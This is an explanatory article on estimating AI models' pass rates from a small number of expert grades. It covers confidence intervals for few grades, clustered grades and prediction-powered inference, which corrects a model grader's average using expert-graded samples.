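# Estimating AI capabilities from a small number of expert grades

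## Expert grades, model graders and what is being estimated

Evaluators usually measure what an AI model can do by giving it a set of tasks, grading its answers and reporting the share that pass. A computer can grade multiple-choice answers, or programs that must pass a fixed suite of tests, at almost no cost. Proofs, medical advice and research code are harder to grade because they can be wrong in ways that only a specialist will notice, and specialists are few, expensive and busy. The evaluator therefore has many answers but few reliable grades, and must estimate from them how good the answers are overall. The statistical methods for doing so come mostly from survey sampling, computer simulation and medical testing. Most of them combine the few expert grades with many cheap grades from another AI model.

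An *expert grade* is a qualified person's judgment of one answer. It serves as the reference value, so an answer counts as good if the expert passes it. A *model grader* is an AI model that grades answers cheaply but makes errors. Many papers call it an LLM (large language model) judge or an autorater.

### Why some answers need an expert

Grading a single research replication by hand can take an expert tens of hours. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found this in *PaperBench*, which had AI agents try to replicate the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Grading took this long even though they had worked with the papers' own authors to split the replications into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, each small enough that someone who knew the paper could check it in under 15 minutes. That is about 416 requirements per paper, or some 35 hours of grading at five minutes each.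 Their model grader cost about $66 per attempt. On partial replications of five papers, it reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human grades. (F1 combines the share of the grader's passes that were right with the share of true passes that it found; 1 is perfect, and random guessing scored 0.49.) Starace and colleagues considered it less accurate than an expert. It ran on o3-mini, a model from early 2025, so a current model may well do better.

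Mathematics shows why graders need to be experts. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems whose proofs nobody had published. They recruited 30 mathematicians, three per problem, who met for two days to grade the resulting 39 proofs. If all 30 worked through both days, that is 60 expert-days, or about a day and a half per proof. The referees repeatedly found proofs that gave meticulous detail on the routine steps but, at the hardest step, appealed to "standard arguments" or cited a paper that did not contain the claimed result. A reader who judged by care and fluency would pass many of these proofs. A model grader might too, which is a reason to check its grades against those of specialists rather than ordinary readers.

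Shorter answers take less expert time to grade, though still a lot. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists spent over 120 hours assessing 40 summaries of medical literature, 30 of them written by AI. Five specialists read each summary, which works out to about 36 minutes per reading and three hours per summary.

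Experts also disagree with one another. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built from the work of many occupations, professionals took over an hour on average to compare pieces of work on the same task, and they agreed with each other 71% of the time. A model grader trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites a correlation of only about 0.41 between human reviewers of the same papers. Expert grades are therefore a noisy reference, but evaluators use them because they have nothing better. Where they can, they collect two or three grades per answer, as the First Proof organisers did.

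Some evaluators have experts write the grading criteria and a model do the grading. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, did this for 15 unanswered research questions, for which no reference answers could exist. Ten scientists described what a good paper on each question would have to establish, a model drafted rubrics from their descriptions, the scientists made 112 edits, and another model used the rubrics to grade 135 AI-written papers. Experts still have to work on the criteria, which is expensive. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing 3,108 rubrics, at about $29.50 per rubric, compared with $0.02 for one written by a model. Expert grades are also still needed to check whether the model applies a rubric as the expert would have.

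### What the score refers to

A pass rate depends on what counts as a pass. The First Proof referees rated each proof on four levels, and the top two (essentially flawless, or in need of minor revisions) counted as passing. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor, the organisers told them to ask whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without checking the correction. Other graders set the threshold differently. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two marking policies for proofs. Under the policy modelled on olympiad marking, a missing nontrivial argument is a substantial error even if the strategy is clear. Under the policy for expert-level mathematics, the same gap is minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it. The same proof can therefore fail under the first policy and pass under the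 second, and statistical methods cannot reconcile the resulting pass rates.

What is being estimated also depends on the tasks. If a model passes 60 of 100 chemistry questions, the evaluator may report 60% as its accuracy on those questions or as an estimate of its accuracy on chemistry questions of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats these as separate quantities. Executive Gov, a trade news site, summarizes benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance across a broader population of similar questions.

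In First Proof, referees read every proof that the four systems produced, so the systems' scores on its ten problems are known, apart from disagreement among referees. The scores are much weaker evidence about research mathematics in general, because ten problems is a small sample and they were not chosen at random. The organisers asked for results with proofs of at most eight pages, tried the candidates on several AI models, dropped two that followed from existing literature, and then chose for balance across fields and difficulty. None of those models had solved any of the final ten. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it gives no formula for converting the score into the share of research problems that AI can solve.

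The statistical papers also differ in what they estimate, often without saying so. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) targets the average over a fixed set of outputs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) targets the mean of a population from which the answers are randomly drawn. The arithmetic is nearly the same, but the margins of error differ.

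### The running example

A model answers 1,000 questions drawn at random from the class of tasks they represent. A model grader grades all 1,000 answers, and experts grade 100 of them, chosen at random. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a protocol for testing AI systems inside companies, proposes this design on the grounds that expert time is "the binding constraint". The 100 answers with both grades are the *expert-graded sample*, of size n. The other 900, which have only a model grade, are the *model-graded pool*, of size N. The grades on the expert-graded sample were as follows.

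| | Model grader passed | Model grader failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts passed | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Experts failed | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

On the remaining 900 answers the model grader passed 585 and failed 315. What share of the model's answers would experts pass?

The experts passed 60 of the 100 answers they graded, so the estimate from their grades alone is 60%. Those answers are a *sample*, a part examined to learn about the whole. The sample is random, meaning that every answer had the same chance of going to an expert. Another random hundred might have given 56% or 65%. *Variance* measures this spread as the average squared distance from the mean. For a single pass-or-fail grade with pass rate p, it is p(1 − p), here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For the average of n independent grades, it is n times smaller, here 0.0024. Its square root, about 4.9 percentage points,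 is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth.

A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives 60% plus or minus 9.6 points, or roughly 50% to 70%. The 95% describes the procedure. If many evaluators repeated the study, each with a new random sample, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. That share is the interval's *coverage*. Nobody can tell from a reported 95% interval that its actual coverage is only 70%, so statisticians check coverage by simulation, where they know the true value.

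The 9.6-point margin applies to the wider class of tasks. For the fixed set of 1,000 answers the margin is about 9.1 points, because the experts have graded a tenth of the set. The gap between the two margins grows with the number of grades. If experts graded all 1,000 answers and passed 600, the pass rate on the fixed set would be 60% with no sampling error, but the pass rate on the wider class would still have a margin of 3 points.

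**Using the model grader alone.** The model grader passed 585 of 900, or 65%. The same formula gives a margin of 3.1 points, so the interval runs from about 62% to 68%. This is a third as wide as the experts' interval, because having nine times as many grades cuts the standard error by a factor of three.

But the formula accounts only for chance in which answers were sampled, not for the grader's mistakes. In the table, the grader failed 6 answers that experts passed and passed 10 that experts failed, a net surplus of 4 passes per hundred. *Bias* is the difference between the average an estimate would have over many repetitions and the true value. An estimate from a random sample of expert grades has no bias, because samples that come out too high balance those that come out too low. If the grader's surplus holds across the whole class, the model grader's estimate has a bias of 4 percentage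 points.

The effect on coverage is severe. Say the true pass rate is 60% and the grader passes 64% of all answers. Then an interval built from 900 model grades contains the true 60% in only about three studies out of ten. More model grades make this worse: with 90,000 the margin shrinks to 0.3 points around the wrong value, and the interval practically never contains the truth. (The 4 points are themselves an estimate from 100 answers. The real surplus could be larger, or the grader could be fair and this sample unlucky.)

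A model grader can agree closely with experts and still lead to false findings. The grader and the experts agree on 84 of the 100 answers in the table. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that discounts agreement by chance, is 0.66, which counts as "substantial" on a widely used scale. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated studies that ran significance tests directly on model grades, and found too many false positives, meaning reported differences that do not exist. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest where agreement was "almost perfect". One of Arawjo's demonstrations used a real model grader with substantial agreement, several models voting and a held-out validation set, and still produced a false finding with high statistical significance.

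The model grades are still useful because they correlate with the expert grades. *Correlation* measures how closely two sets of grades move together, from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (moving in perfect step). In the table it is 0.66, and its square, 0.44, is the share of the variation in expert grades that the model grades explain. A biased grader can still correlate well with the experts. If it marked every essay exactly ten points too high, its correlation with them would be 1, and anyone who knew about the bias could subtract it. A small set of expert grades can show how far off the grader is on average, and the large set of model grades then supplies much of the precision that would otherwise require many more expert grades.

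### Where the methods come from

Survey statisticians worked this out first. In 1938 Jerzy Neyman described two-phase sampling, in which researchers ask many households a cheap question and a few of them an expensive one, then use the relation between the two answers to make the estimate for the whole population more precise. People who run computer simulations developed a similar method, the control variate. They track a quantity whose true average they already know and that is related to the one they want to estimate. When the known quantity comes out too high in a given run, they lower the main estimate in proportion.

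Another method comes from medical testing. A screening test, like a model grader, gives some false positives and some false negatives. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula that estimates the true frequency of a disease from the share of tests that are positive and the test's error rates.

Chaganty and colleagues applied control variates to the evaluation of language systems in 2018. People graded a random subset of outputs, while automatic scores such as ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference text, were computed for all of them. This only slightly reduced the amount of human grading needed, partly because the scores tracked human judgment poorly. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which averages the model grades and corrects that average using the mean error measured on the expert-graded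 sample. PPI accepts predictions from any model and can also estimate other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients. By then language models had become good enough graders to make the correction worthwhile.

Arawjo cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers reported any statistics. The researchers Arawjo spoke to in software engineering, human-computer interaction and even language processing seemed not to know of PPI.

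## How many grades are needed when only experts grade

To know how much expert grading a model grader saves, an evaluator first needs to know how many answers experts would have to grade without one. For a pass rate, that number depends mainly on how narrow the confidence interval has to be.

### The sample-size formula

The 9.6-point margin in the running example came from z × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate, n is the number of independent expert grades and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Call this distance the half-width, h. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

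n = z²p(1 − p)/h²

The evaluator chooses h but does not know p before the study. The cautious choice is p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25, so the sample will be large enough for any pass rate. An evaluator who is confident that the rate is near 90% can use 0.09 instead of 0.25 and needs about a third as many grades.

| Half-width | Grades, 50% pass rate | Expert hours for these | Grades, 90% pass rate | Grades, 50% pass rate, fixed set of 1,000 answers |
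|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | 58 | 35 | 88 |
| 5 points | 385 | 231 | 139 | 278 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 641 | 385 | 517 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 1,441 | 865 | 707 |

The hours are calculated at 36 minutes per grade, the time a headache specialist took to assess one literature summary in the study by Lozano and colleagues.

Because the formula squares h, halving the margin takes four times as many grades. Cutting the running example's margin to 4.8 points takes 400 grades instead of 100, and cutting it to 2.4 points takes 1,600. At 36 minutes per grade, the first halving takes 180 more expert hours and the second takes another 720. Evaluators therefore look for another way to narrow the margin once they have a hundred or so expert grades.

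If experts give partial credit between 0 and 1, the formula still gives enough grades, because such scores vary no more than pass-or-fail grades with the same average, and usually less.

**A fixed set of answers.** The last column of the table applies when the evaluator wants the pass rate on 1,000 particular answers and nothing beyond them. For a set of M answers, the margin shrinks by a factor of √((M − n)/(M − 1)), which is how the running example's 9.6 points became 9.1. If n₀ is the number from the basic formula, the evaluator needs only

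n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/M)

For M = 1,000, this cuts the number of grades from 385 to 278. For M = 100,000, it cuts it only to 383, so the size of the set hardly matters unless the experts grade a good part of it. The percentage of answers graded is therefore a poor guide to precision. Grading 5% gives a margin of about 13.5 points on a set of 1,000 and about 1.4 points on a set of 100,000.

### Which interval to use with few grades

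Suppose experts pass 19 of 20 answers. The interval used so far, called the Wald interval, gives 95% plus or minus 9.6 points, or 85.4% to 104.6%, even though a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. If all 20 answers had passed, the interval would have run from 100% to 100%, which would wrongly imply that 20 grades can prove the model never fails.

The Wald formula calculates the standard error from the observed pass rate, so the standard error is close to zero when that rate is near 100%. But if a model's true pass rate is 80%, at least 19 answers will pass in about 7% of samples of 20 answers.

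Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 avoids this by going through the possible true rates and keeping those that fit the data, each with its own standard error. If the true rate were 80%, the standard error for 20 grades would be 8.9 points, and the observed 95% would lie within 1.96 standard errors (17.5 points) of it, so 80% stays in. If the true rate were 75%, the limit would be 19.0 points and the observed rate would be 20 points away, so 75% drops out. The exact boundaries are 76.4% and 99.1%. With p̂ for the observed pass rate, the formula is

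(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Other methods give the following results for the same 19 passes in 20.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wald (textbook) | 85.4% to 104.6% |
| Bootstrap | 85% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| Bayesian, all pass rates equally likely beforehand | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson ("exact") | 75.1% to 99.9% |

The Wald interval is too short as well as badly placed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that, for samples of 20, coverage averaged across all true rates is 85.1% for Wald and 95.3% for Wilson. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but most statisticians consider it wider than necessary.

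Textbooks often allow the Wald interval once the sample contains at least five or ten expected passes and as many expected failures. Brown, Cai and DasGupta showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001) that this advice is unreliable. With a true rate of 50%, the interval's coverage is 95.1% for 17 grades but 91.9% for 40, although 40 grades easily meet the rule. With a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% for 591 grades and 79.2% for 592.

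The sudden drop happens because failures come in whole numbers. If experts find exactly one failure in 591 answers, the Wald interval ends at 0.5006% and just includes the true rate. With one failure in 592 answers, it ends at 0.4997% and just misses. About 15% of studies find exactly one failure, and at 592 answers all of their intervals miss the true rate.

Many evaluators use the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples at random, with replacement, from the graded answers and recalculates the pass rate each time. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these rates. This works well with large samples, but a small sample may contain only passes or only failures, in which case every resample has the same pass rate. If a model fails 2% of the time, about 74% of samples of 15 answers contain no failures, and the bootstrap interval for those samples is 100% to 100%.

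Arawjo measured the coverage of nominal 95% intervals on simulated pass-or-fail grades, using true pass rates from 2% to 98%. The bootstrap interval contained the true pass rate 69% of the time with 15 grades, 80% with 30, 88% with 50 and 91% with 100. The Wald interval did about as badly, while the Wilson interval's coverage stayed between 94.6% and 96% throughout. The bootstrap did better on samples from real benchmark results, with 86% coverage at 15 grades and 95% at 100, probably because the simulations included so many extreme pass rates. Arawjo still advises against using the bootstrap below 100 items, and his software reports no statistics below 15.

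Researchers disagree about how much of this matters in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal formula and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, assuming the test has many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula for large samples), object that specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds of questions. In their simulations, with all true pass rates equally likely, the normal interval contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time on tests with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and decline to name a sample size above which the normal formula becomes safe.

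There is little reason not to use the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. Standard software includes it, and with larger samples it gives almost the same answer as the Wald interval. For the running example's 60 passes in 100, Wilson gives 50.2% to 69.1% and Wald gives 50.4% to 69.6%. Brown and colleagues also recommend a shortcut for more than 40 grades, which is to add two passes and two failures and then use the Wald formula. In the example, this makes 62 passes in 104 and gives 50.2% to 69.0%.

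### When experts find no failures

Sometimes the evaluator cares mostly about rare failures, such as dangerous medical advice, and the experts find none. The Wald interval is useless in this case. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of 59 passes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if experts find no failure in 59 randomly chosen answers, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

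For other rates, the number of answers needed without a failure is about 3 divided by the rate, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 such answers, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000, or 1,800 expert hours at 36 minutes each. The same rule applies to capabilities. If a model fails 59 randomly chosen tasks in a row, its success rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 5%.

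These are one-sided limits, which put the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is higher. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, uses Wilson intervals and gives an upper limit of 5.6% for no cases in 65, whereas the rule of three gives 4.6%. Both are legitimate, but a report should state which one it uses.

To show that the failure rate is below 5%, the evaluator needs 59 answers if none fail, 93 if one fails, and 124 if two do. The evaluator has to fix the sample size in advance or use a method designed for looking at the data repeatedly. Planning for 59 answers and extending to 93 if one fails gives the model two chances to pass. A model whose failure rate is exactly 5% would pass at one stage or the other about 7.5% of the time, so the claim would no longer have 95% confidence.

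Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes many more grades than showing that the rate is low. A margin of 5 points is almost useless for a failure rate of 2%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) therefore argues for setting the margin relative to the size of the rate. Measuring a 2% rate to within half its value, or 1 point, takes about 750 grades, and measuring a 1% rate with the same relative precision takes about 1,500.

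### Several answers to one question

The formulas above assume that each grade is independent. Grades for several answers to the same question are not independent, because a hard question makes all of its answers more likely to fail. Grades are also related when the questions share a passage of text, a codebase or a topic. Statisticians call a group of related grades a *cluster*.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how alike the grades within a cluster are. It is 0 if two grades from the same cluster are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all grades in a cluster agree. If every cluster has m grades, the variance of the average is larger than for independent grades by the *design effect*:

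design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The formula comes from adding up the correlations between grades in the same cluster. Each grade has m − 1 other grades in its cluster, and each of those adds a share of variance equal to the ICC. Dividing the number of grades by the design effect gives the number of independent grades that would be equally precise.

Suppose the 100 expert grades in the running example came from 20 questions with five answers each, and the ICC was 0.5. The design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 100 grades would be equivalent to about 33 independent ones, and the margin would be 16.6 points instead of 9.6. If an evaluator ignored the clusters and reported 9.6, the interval would have about 74% coverage. Grading more answers to the same 20 questions would not help much, because at this ICC, grades from 20 questions can never be equivalent to more than 40 independent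 ones.

Effects of this size occur in real data. Miller compared standard errors with and without a correction for clusters on three benchmarks, using Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the corrected error was 3.05 times as large, so its 9,622 questions were worth about 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the ratio was 1.88, so its 2,500 questions were worth about 700. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested models on games with many repeated trials and found that intervals allowing for the clusters were a median of 4.1 times as wide as intervals treating the trials as independent.

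Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a question in one run and fail it in the next. According to *evalci* (2026), a software package for analysing evaluations, a model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several runs of each question reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty that comes from the evaluator's choice of questions.

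Miller gives an example where a model's chance of passing a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. If a computer does the grading, the extra runs are worth having because they are nearly free.

Repeated runs on the same question are a poor use of time if an expert has to grade every run. In Miller's example the ICC is one third, so 100 grades spread over 50 questions with two runs each give only as much information as 75 independent grades. One run on each of 100 questions would give 100 independent grades. An evaluator should therefore have experts grade new questions, and repeated runs only when new questions are scarce.

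When there are several runs, the simplest sound analysis is to average the grades for each question and analyze those averages. Pooling all the runs as if they were separate questions makes the interval too narrow. Even standard errors corrected for clustering are unreliable when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on them also contained the true value too rarely in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own pass rate had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

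### How precise recent evaluations can be

The table below compares the sizes of some evaluations from 2025 and 2026 with those of some widely used benchmarks. The margins are Wilson half-widths for a score of 50%, where they are widest. They assume that items are independent and drawn at random from a wider class of tasks, so they understate the uncertainty for all of these tests.

| Evaluation | Independent items | Margin at a 50% score |
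|---|---|---|
| First Proof, one AI system | 10 problems | 26 points |
| PaperBench | 20 papers | 20 points |
| Headache literature summaries written by AI | 30 summaries | 17 points |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | 11 points |
| FrontierMath | about 300 mathematics problems | 5.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 programming tasks | 4.4 points |

The numbers for the last three come from Bowyer and colleagues and are counts of test questions rather than expert grades, since a computer can check the answers. Experts graded every proof in First Proof and every headache summary, and those tests are much smaller. A system that passed five of the ten First Proof problems would have an interval from 24% to 76%. Using three referees per proof makes each verdict more trustworthy but does not increase the number of problems.

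PaperBench's 20 papers contain 8,316 requirements, but these provide less information than 8,316 independent grades would, because requirements from the same paper are related. An agent that cannot load the data, for example, will fail many of them together. With about 416 requirements per paper, even an ICC of 0.05 would give a design effect of almost 22 and leave the equivalent of about 380 independent grades. An ICC of 0.2 would leave about 100. The 20-point margin in the table is an upper limit because agents earn partial credit. The true margin depends on how much scores vary from paper to paper.

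Estimates quickly lose precision when results are broken down by category. FrontierMath's 300 or so problems cover 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) tested a model on questions about ship movements. The model scored 75% on the hand-graded answers, with an interval from 65.7% to 82.5%. It answered all seven questions about detecting anomalies correctly, but the Wilson interval for that result starts at 64.6%.

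## Correcting a model grader's average with expert grades

In the running example, prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the 100 answers with both grades to correct the model grader's average over the other 900. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions, such as field visits to some parcels of the Amazon and satellite-based predictions of forest cover for all of it. In an evaluation, the expert grades are the measurements and the model grades are the predictions.

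### The estimate, step by step

Y is the expert grade of an answer and f is its model grade, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

1. Average the model grades in the model-graded pool. The grader passed 585 of 900 answers, or 65%.
2. Average the grader's error, f − Y, over the expert-graded sample. The error is +1 for the 10 answers that only the grader passed, −1 for the 6 that only the experts passed, and 0 for the other 84. The mean is 4 points.
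3. Subtract the mean error from the average. This gives 65% − 4% = 61%.

As a formula,

PPI estimate = (mean of f over the pool) − (mean of f − Y over the sample)

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the second part the *rectifier*. Survey statisticians have long known the whole expression as the difference estimator.

The estimate can also be written as 60% + (65% − 64%). The grader passed 64% of the sample and 65% of the pool, which suggests that the hundred randomly sampled answers were slightly weaker than the rest, so PPI raises the experts' 60% by one point. The grader affects the estimate only through the difference between its two pass rates, so any general leniency or severity cancels out.

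### Why it is unbiased for any grader

Suppose the grader would pass a share m of all answers in the class of tasks, and experts would pass a share θ. On average over many repetitions of the study, the grader's pool average is m and its mean error on the sample is m − θ. Subtracting the mean error from the pool average therefore gives m − (m − θ) = θ on average, however accurate the grader is.

If a grader passes everything and the experts pass 60% of the sample, the grader's mean error on the sample is 40 points. PPI subtracts that error from the grader's 100% pass rate on the pool and returns 60%, the same as the experts' figure. A grader that tosses a coin also gives an unbiased estimate, though a noisier one. A bad grader can make the estimate less precise, but it cannot bias it.

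This holds only if the experts grade a random sample. Suppose the grader's surplus of passes is 10 points on hard questions and zero on easy ones, and the class contains equal numbers of both, so the true surplus is 5 points. If the experts grade only easy questions, perhaps to save time, they measure no surplus, and the estimate comes out 5 points too high however many answers they grade. The evaluator must also use the same grader with the same instructions on both sets, since changing the prompt would change the error. The grader must not have learned from the expert grades used to measure its error, as discussed at the end of this section.

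### The margin of error

The pool and the sample contain different answers, so chance variation in one average does not affect the other. The variance of the estimate is therefore the sum of two variances:

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Var(f)/N measures how far the pool average might be off by chance, and Var(Y − f)/n does the same for the measured error. With pass-or-fail grades, Var(Y − f) equals the share of answers on which grader and experts disagree, minus the square of the mean error. In the example this is 0.16 − 0.04² = 0.1584. The grader's pass rate of 65% on the pool gives Var(f) = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The variance is then

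0.2275/900 + 0.1584/100 = 0.00025 + 0.00158 = 0.00184

The standard error is 4.3 points, which gives a 95% margin of 8.4 points, compared with a margin of 9.6 points for the experts alone. The interval runs from 52.6% to 69.4%.

Most of the remaining uncertainty (86% of the variance) comes from measuring the grader's error on only 100 answers, and more model grades would not reduce that part. Nine thousand more would cut the margin to about 7.9 points, and no number could cut it below 7.8.

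A grader's usefulness here depends on how much its error varies from one answer to the next, not on the average size of the error. For the grader that marks every essay exactly ten points too high, Var(Y − f) is zero, so a handful of expert grades would be enough to measure the whole error. A grader that is often ten points too high and equally often ten points too low would be much less useful, even though its average error is zero.

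Angelopoulos and colleagues tested PPI on fully labelled data. They repeatedly kept a random subset of the labels, treated the rest as unlabelled, and counted how many labels each method needed to establish a finding. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, PPI needed 189 hand-classified images and the ordinary method needed 449. To show that the Amazon had lost forest, PPI needed 21 labelled parcels instead of 35. In a study of health insurance, it needed 5,569 labels instead of 6,653, only 16% fewer. Intervals that treated the predictions as true labels missed the true value in every application. None of the predictors was a language model grading text, so these results are weak evidence of how many labels PPI would save with a model grader, but the correction works the same way.

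PPI also handles quantities other than averages. Suppose experts score answers from 0 to 10 and the evaluator wants the median. For each candidate value, the evaluator computes the share of model scores in the pool that are at or below it, then adds the difference between the expert and model shares in the expert-graded sample. The confidence interval contains the candidates whose corrected share is within its margin of error of 50%. For regression coefficients, the original method needed a similar search over combinations of values, which was impractical with more than two or three coefficients. A follow-up paper removed that search and also fixed a more serious weakness.

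### Choosing how much weight the model grades get

PPI can be less precise than the expert grades alone. In the running example, a worse grader might also pass 60% of answers but disagree with the experts on 30 of the 100 they graded, passing 15 that they failed and failing 15 that they passed. Var(Y − f) would then be 0.30, larger than the expert grades' variance of 0.24. PPI's margin would be 11.2 points, compared with 9.6 for the expert grades alone.

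Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a tuning weight λ on the model grades:

estimate = (mean of Y over the sample) + λ × (mean of f over the pool − mean of f over the sample)

With λ = 0 the estimate is the experts' average, and with λ = 1 it is the original PPI estimate. It is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, because the two averages of f have the same expected value.

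To find the best weight, write the variance as a function of λ. It needs the *covariance*, Cov(Y, f), which is positive if the two grades tend to be high together. For pass-or-fail grades it equals the share of answers that both pass, minus the product of the two pass rates. In the running example, that is 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.64 = 0.156. The variance is

Var(Y)/n − 2λ Cov(Y, f)/n + λ² Var(f) (1/n + 1/N)

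Plotted against λ, this is a U-shaped curve. It starts at the experts' variance when λ = 0, falls for as long as a small increase in λ takes away more through the covariance term than it adds through the squared term, and then rises again. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

λ* = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) Var(f))

In the example, Var(f) on the sample is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304 and 1 + n/N is 1.11, so λ* = 0.156/0.256 = 0.61. The estimate is 60% + 0.61 × 1% = 60.6%. Substituting λ* into the variance gives

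(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

where ρ² is the squared correlation, 0.44 here. The result is 0.0024 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.9) = 0.00145, and the margin is 7.5 points.

| Weight on the model grades | Estimate | Margin | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (experts alone) | 60.0% | 9.6 points | 100 |
| 1 (original PPI) | 61.0% | 8.4 points | 131 |
| 0.61 (optimal) | 60.6% | 7.5 points | 166 |

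(*PPI++* estimates Var(f) from all 1,000 model grades instead of the sample's 100. This gives a weight of 0.62 and the same estimate to one decimal place.)

If the evaluator only wants the pass rate on these particular 1,000 answers, the estimate is still 60.6%, but the margin falls to 6.8 points, compared with 9.1 for the expert grades alone.

In large samples, tuning the weight cannot make the estimate less precise than the experts' average, because the optimal variance is the experts' variance minus a multiple of ρ², which cannot be negative. If the grader is useless, ρ² and the optimal weight are both zero, and the estimate is the experts' average. The weight also doesn't have to be exactly optimal, since any weight between zero and twice λ* gives a lower variance than the experts alone. For the worse grader above, λ* is 0.34, so the range ends at 0.68 and full weight falls outside it.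 With the optimal weight, its margin is 9.0 points instead of 11.2.

The guarantee concerns precision over many studies, so in a particular study the tuned estimate can still be further from the truth than the experts' average. It also assumes that the evaluator knows λ*. In practice the evaluator estimates λ* from the same expert grades, and with only a few dozen grades that estimate can be poor enough to make the interval unreliable.

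The optimal weight can be negative. If a grader tended to pass the answers that experts fail, its grades would still be informative, and the formula would count them with the opposite sign. A negative weight causes no problem when estimating an average, but for some other quantities the software has to restrict the weight to between 0 and 1.

Angelopoulos and colleagues checked the tuning by simulation. They drew true values from a standard normal distribution, added noise to make predictions, and used 10,000 unlabelled predictions. With little noise, the tuned intervals were about as narrow as those of the original PPI. With a lot of noise, they were close to those from the labels alone. With moderate noise, they were clearly narrower than both. According to the formulas, when the noise has the same standard deviation as the true values, the original PPI gives the same margin of error as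 the labels alone, while the tuned version cuts it by about 29%. When the noise's standard deviation is twice as large, the original PPI doubles the margin from the labels alone, while the tuned version cuts it by 11%.

### Effective sample size

To express the gain in expert grades, divide the experts' variance by that of the combined estimate and multiply by n. With the optimal weight, this gives

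effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

In the example, an evaluator without a model grader would have needed 100/(1 − 0.44 × 0.9), or about 166, expert grades to get a margin of 7.5 points. The headache specialists took 36 minutes per grade, so the 66 extra grades would have taken about 40 expert hours.

The factor N/(n + N) accounts for the limited size of the pool. With an unlimited pool, the factor would be 1 and the 100 grades would have an effective sample size of 179. With a pool the same size as the sample, it would be one half and the effective sample size would be 128.

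Simulations by Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* provide a test of this formula. They simulated 500 expert grades and 1,000 model grades with a correlation of 0.9, and applied a version of PPI that computes its intervals by bootstrap. The effective sample size was about 1,100, close to the 1,087 given by the formula. At a correlation of 0.1, it was still about 500. Coverage stayed close to the intended 90% at every correlation they tried, while intervals from the model grades alone almost never contained the true value.

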